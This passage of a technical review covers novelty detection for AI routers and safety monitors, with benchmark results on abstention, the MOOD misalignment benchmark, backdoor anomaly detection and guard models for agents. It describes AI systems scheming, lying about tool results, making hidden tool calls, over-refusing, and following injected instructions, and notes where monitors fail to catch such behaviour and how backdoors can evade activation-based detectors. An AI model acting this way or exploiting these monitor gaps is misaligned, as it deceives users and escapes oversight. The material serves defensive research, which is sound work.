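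Li and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, one with ordinary training and one with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their sets of novel classes, but not on handwritten digits, probably because the training outliers were photographs. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, and by over 10% on familiar classes in a changed style.

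The second loss applies to a wide range of inputs, so the classifier learns to be uncertain about much that lies outside its training data, including inputs from known domains in an unfamiliar form. A router would probably become uncertain about medical questions written in slang or in another language, which the medicine evaluator might have judged correctly. Before using outlier exposure, a developer should measure routing accuracy on such questions as well as the detection rate.

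### When novelty detection can be learned

Both methods need examples because known inputs alone may not contain enough information. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved several results about when known inputs are enough. They call detection learnable if some training algorithm that uses only known inputs gets ever closer to the best available classifier as its data grow, for every combination of known and novel inputs under consideration.

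Let R_in(h) be the error of classifier h on known inputs, R_out(h) its error on novel ones, and α the share of novel inputs in the traffic. The overall error is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be learned only if, for every α,

lowest R_α = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out.

A different classifier may achieve each minimum on the right-hand side, but a single classifier has to do both jobs on the left. The condition therefore requires that sorting known inputs as well as possible never conflicts with rejecting novel ones as well as possible.

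Adding a category for everything else fails when known and novel inputs overlap. Suppose a tenth of medical questions ask about a drug's dose without mentioning the patient, and half of veterinary questions are indistinguishable from them. A router can accept these questions and let through half of the novel inputs, or reject them and turn away a tenth of the known ones. Assume it handles everything else perfectly. If 5% of the traffic is veterinary, accepting gives an overall error of 2.5% and rejecting gives 9.5%. If 40% is veterinary, accepting gives 20% and rejecting gives 6%. The right choice depends on how common veterinary questions are, but a training set of medical questions is the same in both cases, so no algorithm trained on it can make the right choice in both.

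Removing the overlap isn't always enough. Fang and colleagues also prove that learning fails when a classifier of limited flexibility can accept infinitely many different inputs and the novel inputs may be anything outside the known ones. This second result doesn't formally apply to a text router, because the number of texts of limited length is finite, but no training set could cover more than a tiny part of them.

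The theorems rule out a general guarantee but leave room for detectors that work on particular kinds of input. In a later version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues argue that learning is possible for images when the novel ones differ clearly from the known ones in both subject and style. They also conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, under which several of the negative results become positive. Perfect detection is still impossible when known and novel inputs overlap.

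An extra class or outlier exposure gives the algorithm some novel inputs. In the veterinary example, these inputs could show which questions overlap, but the algorithm would still need information about how common those questions are in the traffic. It couldn't separate two questions with identical wording, whatever examples it was given.

### Out-of-scope requests in CLINC150

The best-known test for text is CLINC150, which Stefan Larson and colleagues released in 2019. It contains short requests to a chatbot, some from 150 known categories, called intents, and others labeled out-of-scope because they fit none of them. Larson and colleagues found that the classifiers of the time sorted known requests well but struggled to identify the out-of-scope ones. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) notes that two earlier papers on grouping texts with language models left out CLINC150's out-of-scope requests.

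In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested three newer systems on a version with 4,500 known and 1,000 out-of-scope test requests. Two were classifiers trained with an extra out-of-scope class. One was a simple classifier based on word counts, and the other was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The third system, Claude Haiku 4.5, had no training on the task. It received only the list of intents and was allowed to answer "out of scope". The last column of the table is calculated from the reported recall and F1.

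| System | Known requests sorted correctly | Out-of-scope requests caught | Known requests wrongly rejected (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 90.7% | 36.4% | 44 of 4,500 |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | 11 of 4,500 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | 158 of 4,500 |

Rodrigues and Vas recommend the language model where out-of-scope handling is critical for safety. The gap in detection is large, but part of it may come from how readily each system rejects requests. RoBERTa rejected almost no known requests, so a developer could make it reject more and catch more out-of-scope ones. The comparison doesn't include RoBERTa's detection rate at 158 false alarms. CLINC150 has also been public since 2019, so Claude Haiku 4.5's training data may include some of it.

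The language model also sent more known requests to the wrong intent, about 330 compared with 170 for RoBERTa. If all errors were equally bad, the language model would be the better router only when more than about 20% of requests were out-of-scope. Missing a novel input is often worse than misrouting a known one, which would lower that threshold.

The trained classifier is faster, taking 2.4 milliseconds per request compared with about a second for the language model, but the language model is easier to maintain. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the intents, it got 96.8% of requests right on that half and none on the other, because it had no outputs for those intents. The language model scored about 94% on each half after they changed the list of intents in its prompt. With the language model, a developer who adds an evaluator for shipping could start routing questions to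 it the same day.

### A small classifier with a language model behind it

A pipeline can call the language model only for doubtful inputs. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, UDRIL, built for a company's chatbot.

1. A small classifier gives each known intent a probability.
2. A separate function tries to reconstruct the request's features from patterns in the training data. A large reconstruction error means that the request is unlike the training requests.
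3. If the error is below a threshold, the system accepts the classifier's top intent and stops.
4. Otherwise, it sends the request to a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, with descriptions of the three most probable intents.
5. The language model picks one of the three or answers "out of scope".

Suppose a router has six domains, and the ship question has a large reconstruction error. The language model might receive the question with medicine, law and finance as the options, and it should answer "out of scope".

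Zaera and colleagues trained the language model for this without any real out-of-scope requests. They made two examples from each training request. The first lists the classifier's top three intents, and the correct answer is the request's true intent. The second lists three intents drawn at random from all except the true one, and the correct answer is "out of scope". A question about how much ibuprofen an adult can take might appear once with medicine, law and finance (answer: medicine) and once with law, cooking and sport (answer: out of scope).

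The second kind of example is probably too easy. Law, cooking and sport have nothing to do with ibuprofen, but in use the language model always receives the three intents that the classifier rates most plausible. For a veterinary question, those would include medicine. Building the examples from the classifier's top candidates, with only the true intent removed, would make them harder and more realistic.

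The training also teaches the model to answer "out of scope" whenever the right intent is missing from the list. This can happen with an ordinary request if the classifier ranks its true intent fourth. A router with only a few domains can avoid the problem by listing them all.

When every request in the company's own data was sent to the language model, training raised the share of out-of-scope requests caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the rejected requests had a known intent. On three public chatbot datasets, UDRIL's average F1 over known and out-of-scope requests was 0.761, compared with 0.628 without the training and 0.752 for an earlier two-step method from *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024).

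Sending every request to the language model gave 0.757, so skipping the familiar-looking ones did not reduce performance on these datasets. The risk is that a novel request looks familiar at step 2 and never reaches the language model. That step relies on the classifier's features, which may not distinguish a veterinary question from a medical one.

### Whether language models choose "none"

Adding "none" to a list helps only if the model picks it when nothing else fits. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) removed every correct option from the lists it gave to three decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. With no "none of the above" option, Jev and Liquid d1 answered every list, while GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer many of them. Across the lists the models answered, the top option's average probability ranged from 0.49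 to 0.87.

Munot then added "none of the above" as the only correct answer. The table shows the share of lists on which each model picked it.

| The other options | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools picked at random | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Encyclopedia passages picked at random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages that came with the question but don't support its answer | 84% | 88% | 79% |
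| Human-rights articles that the case did not violate | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The pattern matches the difference between far and near novelty. The models nearly always rejected unrelated options and usually rejected loosely related ones. In the last row, each case is a human rights complaint, so several articles are likely to look relevant. But a correct "none" also requires predicting that a court found no violation, so the low figures partly reflect how hard rulings are to predict.

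A model that often picks "none" may just be cautious. To check for this, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 questions about Arctic research, each in two versions. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both offered the option "I abstain from answering". The table shows how often five of the models abstained.

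| Model | Correct answer listed | Correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (listed as "ChatGPT Astra") | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Removing the answer raised abstention by an average of only five points across the eight models. The differences between models were far larger, so the abstention rate mostly measured each model's general caution.

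Ignorance explains some of this, since a model that doesn't know the answer has reason to abstain in both versions. But it can't explain the result for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained when the answer was missing, even though its reported scores imply that it chose correctly on roughly 58% of questions when the answer was listed. The wording may matter too, because "none of the above" is a claim about the options, while "I abstain" only declines to answer. No experts reviewed the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options could be right.

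Other tests also found that models differ in how readily they choose such an option. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right answers from questions about videos, and the models gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to questions that already listed a correct answer. On one set of science questions, 16 small models chose it at rates ranging from 1.5% to 86.5%. The model that chose it most often lost 49 points of accuracy as a result.

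A "none" option only works if "none" can be a correct answer to the question. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) restricts the option to questions that need an exact answer rather than an approximate one. If a router's prompt asks which domain is closest to the input, "none" is never correct, because some domain is always closest, even for the ship question. The prompt can allow for "none" by asking which evaluator is qualified to judge the input.

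### The number and overlap of categories

Models seem to get worse at choosing "none" correctly as the list of known categories grows. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* varied the number and breadth of the listed intents and found that language models detected out-of-scope requests better when the intents were few and narrow. Longer lists hurt this detection more than they hurt accuracy on known requests. *Beyond the Known* (2024) found that ChatGPT detected novel banking requests best with five known intents and got steadily worse with more, as it confused their labels with one another.

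Routers usually have few domains, which helps, but the domains are broad. A developer could narrow the "medicine" label without lengthening the list by describing it as "drug doses, symptoms and surgery in humans". Long lists may also be less of a problem than they were, since Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 when choosing among 150 intents.

Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, shortened the list of intents for each request, keeping only those a small classifier rated most probable, up to a combined probability of 85%. On conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, this cut the list from eight intents to about half that. The best language model's F1 for detecting out-of-scope remarks rose from 33 to 45. However, the reported scores imply that the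 test had only 27 such remarks and that the model caught nine of them instead of six.

On dialogue from television shows, with 30 intents, the same method cut the list by about 80%, but detection by that model rose only from 28 to 29. If the list's length were the main problem, the larger cut should have helped more. Castillo-López and colleagues note that many remarks in these shows fit more than one intent. People who had seen a few examples reached only 63, so some of the labels may be close to arbitrary.

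Overlap also causes trouble when two options are correct. In Munot's tests, the models gave one correct option an average of 55 to 74 percentage points more probability than another. On the lawsuit question, a router that did this might give medicine nearly all the probability and make law seem irrelevant. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each domain would in principle solve this, and a "no" to every domain would mean "none". But in eight of nine comparisons where several options were correct, separate questions identified the exact set less often than a single list did.

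### Model size and reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether larger models, or models that reason at length, are better at recognising that nothing fits. It contains over 35,000 questions without a definite answer, from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine. A model passes if it expresses doubt or points out the problem instead of giving a definite answer.

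Model size made almost no difference to how well Llama abstained, across versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions but didn't improve its abstention, which fell on some datasets. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact.

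They suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct final answers, which gives a model no reason to decline. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention. This is encouraging for routing, where the developer writes the prompt and can explain when to choose "none". Routing is a different task, though, because a question can have a good answer and still belong to none of the router's domains.

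The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and results for newer ones are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models pictures, along with instructions that a robot couldn't properly carry out. In the GPT 5.4 family, model size again had little effect on abstention, and more reasoning again reduced it. Across six models, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the picture, but 2.6% when the instruction could refer to several objects.

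Some of the latest models decline to answer readily, sometimes too readily. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked AI agents questions about satellite images and let them answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. On the 12 questions where that was correct, ten models each gave it in at least 30 of 36 attempts. But GPT-6 Astra also gave it in 38.8% of attempts at recognition questions that did have an answer, usually stopping after two or three steps and often without looking at an image. It declined every time on 25 of these questions, 12 of which Claude Opus 5.5 consistently got right.

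Declining more often can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough wrong answers. On the recognition questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra declined 58.5% of the time and was right in 98.0% of its remaining attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined 8.9% of the time and was right in 75.9% of the rest. Over all attempts, Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than GPT-6 Astra (about 69% against 41%), but also more wrong ones (about 22% against 1%).

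## Novelty detectors alongside safety monitors

A guard model learns to recognise harm from particular examples, so its safety score may be unreliable for a conversation unlike those examples. Some researchers therefore run a novelty detector alongside it to measure whether the conversation resembles the training data. A conversation should pass only if it is rated both safe and familiar. A pipeline without a physical-harm specialist would label the request to poison a neighbour's dog safe, but the novelty detector might still catch it because it looks unlike anything in the training data.

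### Adding the two scores

Feng and colleagues combine the scores in a weighted sum,

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_novelty(x),

and flag a conversation when S(x) exceeds a threshold. The weight λ is needed partly because the scales differ. Their Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's logits are much smaller. They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of known kinds of harm caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. This requires no novel examples, which a developer wouldn't have either.

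A weighted sum can pass a conversation even when one of the two scores is high. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 4. For a conversation with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 80, the total is −1 + 8 = 7, so the monitor flags it. If the guard score is −5 and the distance is the same, the total is 3, and the conversation passes. A guard model that is confidently wrong can therefore cancel the novelty detector's warning. Separate thresholds would avoid this, but each would add its own false alarms.

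### The MOOD benchmark

Testing a guard model on a new kind of failure is hard because existing guard models have trained on huge safety datasets, and any new failure that researchers discover will probably end up in the next generation's training data. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark they released in May 2026. They fine-tune their own monitors on a dataset that leaves out certain known failures, then test the monitors on those failures.

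The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations. Its prompts come from an existing dataset, and a language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored how harmful each response was. The seven held-out types of failure are:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it, and the assistant complies.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant lies about a software tool, such as by announcing that it has created a playlist when the tool returned an error.
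- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly does something the user didn't ask for, such as emailing the user's data to a third party.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security holes.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's visible reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user lavishly instead of answering truthfully.
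- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful behaviour.

The first four have unfamiliar prompts. The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses.

The base models' pretraining data may have described all of these held-out failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that models mostly learn which behaviour counts as unsafe after pretraining. They also used a language model to search the guard training data for the failures. It reported few, and they attribute most of those reports to its mistakes. It reported controlling responses most often, in 7.8% of the conversations it checked. If some of those reports were correct, controlling responses are less novel than the other failures.

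### What the monitors caught

The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Each monitor's threshold is set so that it flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The average covers the seven rows above it.

| Conversations flagged | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
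| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven new types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
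| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, of 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors, but these include the known kinds of harm. With or without those, the detectors add seven or eight percentage points. Nearly all of the gain is on failures that the guard model already caught some of the time. Insecure code and both kinds of deception about tools still go almost undetected.

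Loosening the guard model's threshold also achieves much of the gain without a detector. When Feng and colleagues let the guard model flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its average, including known harms, rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. The detector was more useful at this looser threshold, where the guard model with Mahalanobis distance averaged 56.3%.

They also conclude that adding detectors helps more than making the guard model 20 times larger, but this holds for only one of the two model families they tested. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard model with both detectors caught an average of 29.9% of the new failures, compared with 28.5% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. With Gemma 2, the smallest guard model with both detectors caught 27.4%, while the largest alone caught 32.9%.

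The last row of the table shows the main drawback. With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged nearly all of the harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of those with insecure code, so it was far more sensitive to a change of language than to a security flaw. Adding 20 Swahili examples cut these false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%, counting known harms. Twenty examples are probably enough because Mahalanobis distance measures deviation relative to normal variation. English conversations hardly vary in the direction that separates them from Swahili, so even 20 Swahili conversations greatly increase the variation in that direction. But this also makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, so the guard model is left to catch them.

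A compromise that needs fewer resources may be to ask a language model how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable. Combined with the guard model, this certainty score caught an average of 34.0% of the new failures and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

### Why ensembles and perplexity fell short

Feng and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest of their scores. The ensemble caught an average of 29.5% of the new failures, slightly less than a single guard model. An ensemble can help when one model flags a failure that the others miss, but these models' scores were highly correlated. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of some safe conversations, so the threshold must be higher to keep false alarms at 1%.

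Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict safe conversations, so a conversation unlike them should have a high perplexity. But this score averages over all tokens, so it can miss a conversation in which only a few tokens look unusual. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator.

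If the model gives each token in a 400-token conversation a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises only to 2.3. A harmless conversation on a slightly less familiar subject, with a probability of 0.4 for every token, scores higher, at 2.5. Flattery is easier to detect because it runs through the whole response. If half the tokens had a probability of 0.2, the perplexity would be 3.2. A developer could score short passages separately and keep the highest score, but any odd passage in a harmless conversation would then raise an alarm.

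Perplexity also misses attacks written in fluent language. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) tested perplexity on hand-written jailbreak templates for a Llama 2 model. AUROC ranged from 0.43, worse than chance, for a template with instructions to act as if in a developer mode, to 0.97 for one that surrounds the request with distracting tasks.

Mahalanobis distance did better on the tool failures, perhaps because it doesn't average over tokens. Feng and colleagues computed it from the guard model's activations at the last token, where the guard model makes its decision. The combined monitor caught 38.1% of the new failures on average with these activations, and 32.1% with activations from the original pretrained model. The guard model's advantage is surprising if the detector is meant to detect novelty, because a guard model may discard features that don't help to separate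 safe from unsafe.

One possible explanation is that the distance partly measures harm. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The detector's reference data contain only safe conversations, so the distance also grows towards the unsafe end of that line. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using the guard model's evidence twice.

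They also observe that the detector helped most with failures far from this line, such as insecure code. But they measured relative improvement, which is infinite when the guard model alone catches nothing. In that experiment, recall rose from zero to 3.2% on insecure code and from 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks.

### More varied training data

A developer could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalises. To test this, Feng and colleagues added six of the seven new types to the training data and measured recall on the seventh, repeating the test for each type. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall on the missing type was 51.8%, compared with 31.3% for the original guard model and 39.2% with both detectors. The broader training also beat the pair of detectors on average for the other five base models.

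Part of this improvement comes from similarity between some of the types. For example, training on one kind of deception about tools helps with the other. To separate the effect of similarity from that of variety, Feng and colleagues also trained guard models with one extra type each and counted a failure as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. If a guard model learns something general from variety, a single model trained on all six types should do better than these six models together.

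| Type left out of training | Original guard | Any of six guards, one extra type each | One guard, six extra types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

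The single model did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls, but not on most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. The comparison somewhat favors the six models, though, because each has its own 1% false-alarm rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations.

Detection of insecure code stayed below 2% even when the training data included six other kinds of failure. Catching it may require training examples of insecure code or an evaluator that understands code. Feng and colleagues report no test that combines novelty detectors with the more broadly trained guard models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detectors would still add anything.

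### Modelling only safe prompts

Ganguly and colleagues replace the guard model altogether. Their system, T3, learns what safe prompts look like and treats anything sufficiently different as a possible threat. It never trains on harmful examples. It works as follows:

1. Three existing text encoders each convert the prompt into a vector. The remaining comparisons use each encoder separately.
2. Around each of m safe reference prompts, T3 draws a ball just large enough to reach its k nearest reference prompts. "Precision" is 1 if the new prompt falls inside any of these balls and 0 otherwise. "Density" is the number of balls it falls inside, divided by km.
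3. T3 then draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts being tested. "Recall" is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and "coverage" is 1 if there are any.
4. This gives four numbers per encoder, or twelve in total. A density model fitted to the same twelve numbers for safe prompts scores how unusual the combination is.

For example, suppose the reference prompts lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and k is 1. Each ball then has a radius of 1. A new prompt at 2.5 falls inside two balls, and one at 7 falls inside none.

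Ganguly and colleagues tried two density models. One is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The other is a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the safe data. The table compares some of their results with those of DuoGuard, a conventional guard model. FPR@95 is used here in its safety sense, the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged.

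| Source of harmful prompts | T3 with SVM, AUROC | T3 with mixture, AUROC | T3 with SVM, FPR@95 | DuoGuard, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994 | 0.989 | 2.0% | 0.827 |
| Davidson (hate speech in tweets) | 0.991 | 0.987 | 3.5% | 0.895 |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 0.925 | 17.2% | 0.879 |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 0.968 | 17.3% | 0.824 |
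| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 0.758 | 58.5% | 0.801 |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 0.728 | 87.6% | 0.853 |
| XSTest (short, plain questions) | 0.580 | 0.679 | 87.6% | 0.842 |

The SVM version scored at least 0.96 on all six toxicity and hate-speech datasets. On XSTest, T3 was much closer to chance and well behind DuoGuard. T3 therefore seems to work when harmful text looks different from a normal prompt, and to do worse when a user asks for something harmful in an ordinary way.

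T3 is fast enough to check a response while a model is still writing it. Running it every 20 words or so added between 1.5% and 6% to generation time. However, its accuracy depends on the encoders in ways Ganguly and colleagues don't explain. AUROC on Civil Comments fell from 0.968 to 0.881 with a larger encoder of 4 billion parameters.

The test setup may also overstate T3's performance, because its "recall" and "coverage" features depend on which other prompts are in the test. If many similar harmful prompts arrive together, each has close neighbours, so its ball is small and contains few safe reference prompts. A single harmful prompt among ordinary traffic would have a larger ball and might look more normal. Without these two features, T3 wrongly flagged between 21% and 35% of safe prompts when catching 95% of harmful ones, compared with under 2% for the full system on the same datasets.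 An operator who checks prompts one at a time may get a false-alarm rate closer to 21–35%.

### Detecting harm or detecting a source

In most of these tests, the harmful prompts came from one dataset and the safe prompts, mainly instructions written for AI assistants, came from others. A detector that separated tweets from instructions, without detecting harm at all, would do very well on OffensEval. Harmless tweets would be a good control, but Ganguly and colleagues report no such test. They do report stable AUROC for harmful prompts in 14 languages, but without a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in each language, it is unclear whether T3 is responding to the harm or the language.

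Two of their tests vary the source less. The first used pairs of responses from a single dataset, treating the response that annotators preferred as safe and the other as harmful. No method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because the "safe" responses also contain toxic content and the two responses may differ by a single word. That explanation seems fair, so the test provides little evidence for or against the methods' ability to detect harm.

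The second test, on OR-Bench, is more favourable to T3. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and safe prompts that sound risky. After training on 3,500 of the safe prompts, the SVM version of T3 separated the remaining safe prompts from the toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.934. T3 can therefore detect more than a change of dataset if its training data have the right style, although the safe and toxic prompts may still differ in how they were written. But T3 loses nearly all its advantage over conventional guard models on this test. DuoGuard's AUROC was 0.931, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 15% of safe prompts at 95% recall, compared with 25% for the SVM version of T3.

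In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the influence of dataset identity more directly by training simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations, using 18 datasets. AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out for testing. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models.

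A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Knowing the dataset can reveal the label, because several of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. The problem also appears in datasets that mix the two, where the gap was 12.5 points. Fomin also found that 28% to 44% of the most influential features depended on particular datasets, losing their weight or reversing their meaning when one dataset was removed. Reweighting the examples and other standard remedies didn't close the gap.

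These were supervised classifiers, trained with labels that showed which differences mattered. A novelty detector has no such labels, so it may be even more likely to respond to a dataset's style. A comparable test of T3 would leave out one source of harmless text at a time and count the false alarms on that source.

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a classifier built on Llama-8B embeddings had an F1 of 93.1 on familiar data but 79.1 when trained on one safety dataset and tested on another. Some of that gap may exist because harmful prompts are more common in one dataset than the other. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that detectors based on wording rely heavily on instructional phrasing, which also appears in harmless recipes and manuals.

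A detector can flag a larger share of harmless prompts in real traffic than in curated data, even with the same threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's internal representations with those of harmless and malicious examples. They set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions that T3 also uses as safe data. The same threshold flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. T3's published false-alarm rates come from held-out curated prompts, so they could also be too low for real traffic.

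Setting the threshold on real traffic reduces false alarms, but Tehabsim and colleagues found that it also reveals attacks the detectors mostly miss, including some on which they have a high AUROC. Changing the reference examples to catch one family of attacks sometimes worsened detection of others.

### Unusual computation

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, even when the input looks ordinary. A developer records the model's internal activity on trusted inputs and flags later inputs that produce different activity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) explains that, unlike many methods for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates), this approach doesn't assume that the cause is a rare word or pattern. The study tests several detectors, including Mahalanobis distance on activations, on models trained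 to behave differently in certain contexts.

The results on planted backdoors are encouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that once a model had learned a simple trigger well, both its new method and existing activation-based methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.94. But the existing methods are vulnerable to an attacker who trains the model to keep its activations similar with and without the trigger. The new method doesn't depend on activation patterns, and it detected a backdoor of this kind perfectly.

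A backdoor is an unusually clear-cut test because a backdoored model has two modes of behaviour. A medicine evaluator that misjudges a question about deck cargo may be processing it much as it would a medical question, so there may be no second mode to detect.

### From harmful content to harmful actions

Guard models built for harmful text can also lose accuracy when they monitor agents. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of violations in a hand-made set but only 54% of the malicious goals in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. The false-alarm rates were 9% and 10%, respectively.

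The AgentDojo figure comes from only 35 attack goals, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 38% to 70%. Ray also gave the guard model isolated instructions instead of complete tool calls with their history. Some of these instructions look harmless unless you know that an attacker wrote them. The test therefore shows a mismatch between the guard model's categories and the agent's risks, but doesn't measure how the guard model would perform in a running system.

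*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that this mismatch is fundamental. The text of a bomb recipe is itself harmful, whereas deleting an account is harmful only if nobody authorised it. The paper describes a model that was trained to resist attacks but still followed a planted request to "demonstrate" account deletion. The model complied with 78% of such attacks, which contained none of the words it had learned to associate with danger.

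Another experiment by Ray supports part of this argument. It used 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted material in the other. A judge that saw only the action couldn't tell the versions apart. When the judge also saw where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest. An evaluator can therefore be given the missing information, but it has to be capable of using it.

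The models monitored by guard models have a similar weakness. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models and found that they sometimes refused a harmful request in text but attempted the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety.

Adding a novelty detector may not help much here, since a planted instruction to delete an account can look like any other request. In MOOD, the best combination of a guard model and a detector caught only 9.7% of hidden tool calls, using a detector based on a language model's stated certainty. Training on the right kind of data looks more promising. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents a guard model trained to judge tool calls, which caught between 89% and 97% of unsafe calls on the three parts of its benchmark. Such a model is useful only if the router detects that an ordinary-looking request involves an action and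 sends the request to that model.

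## Inputs designed to look familiar

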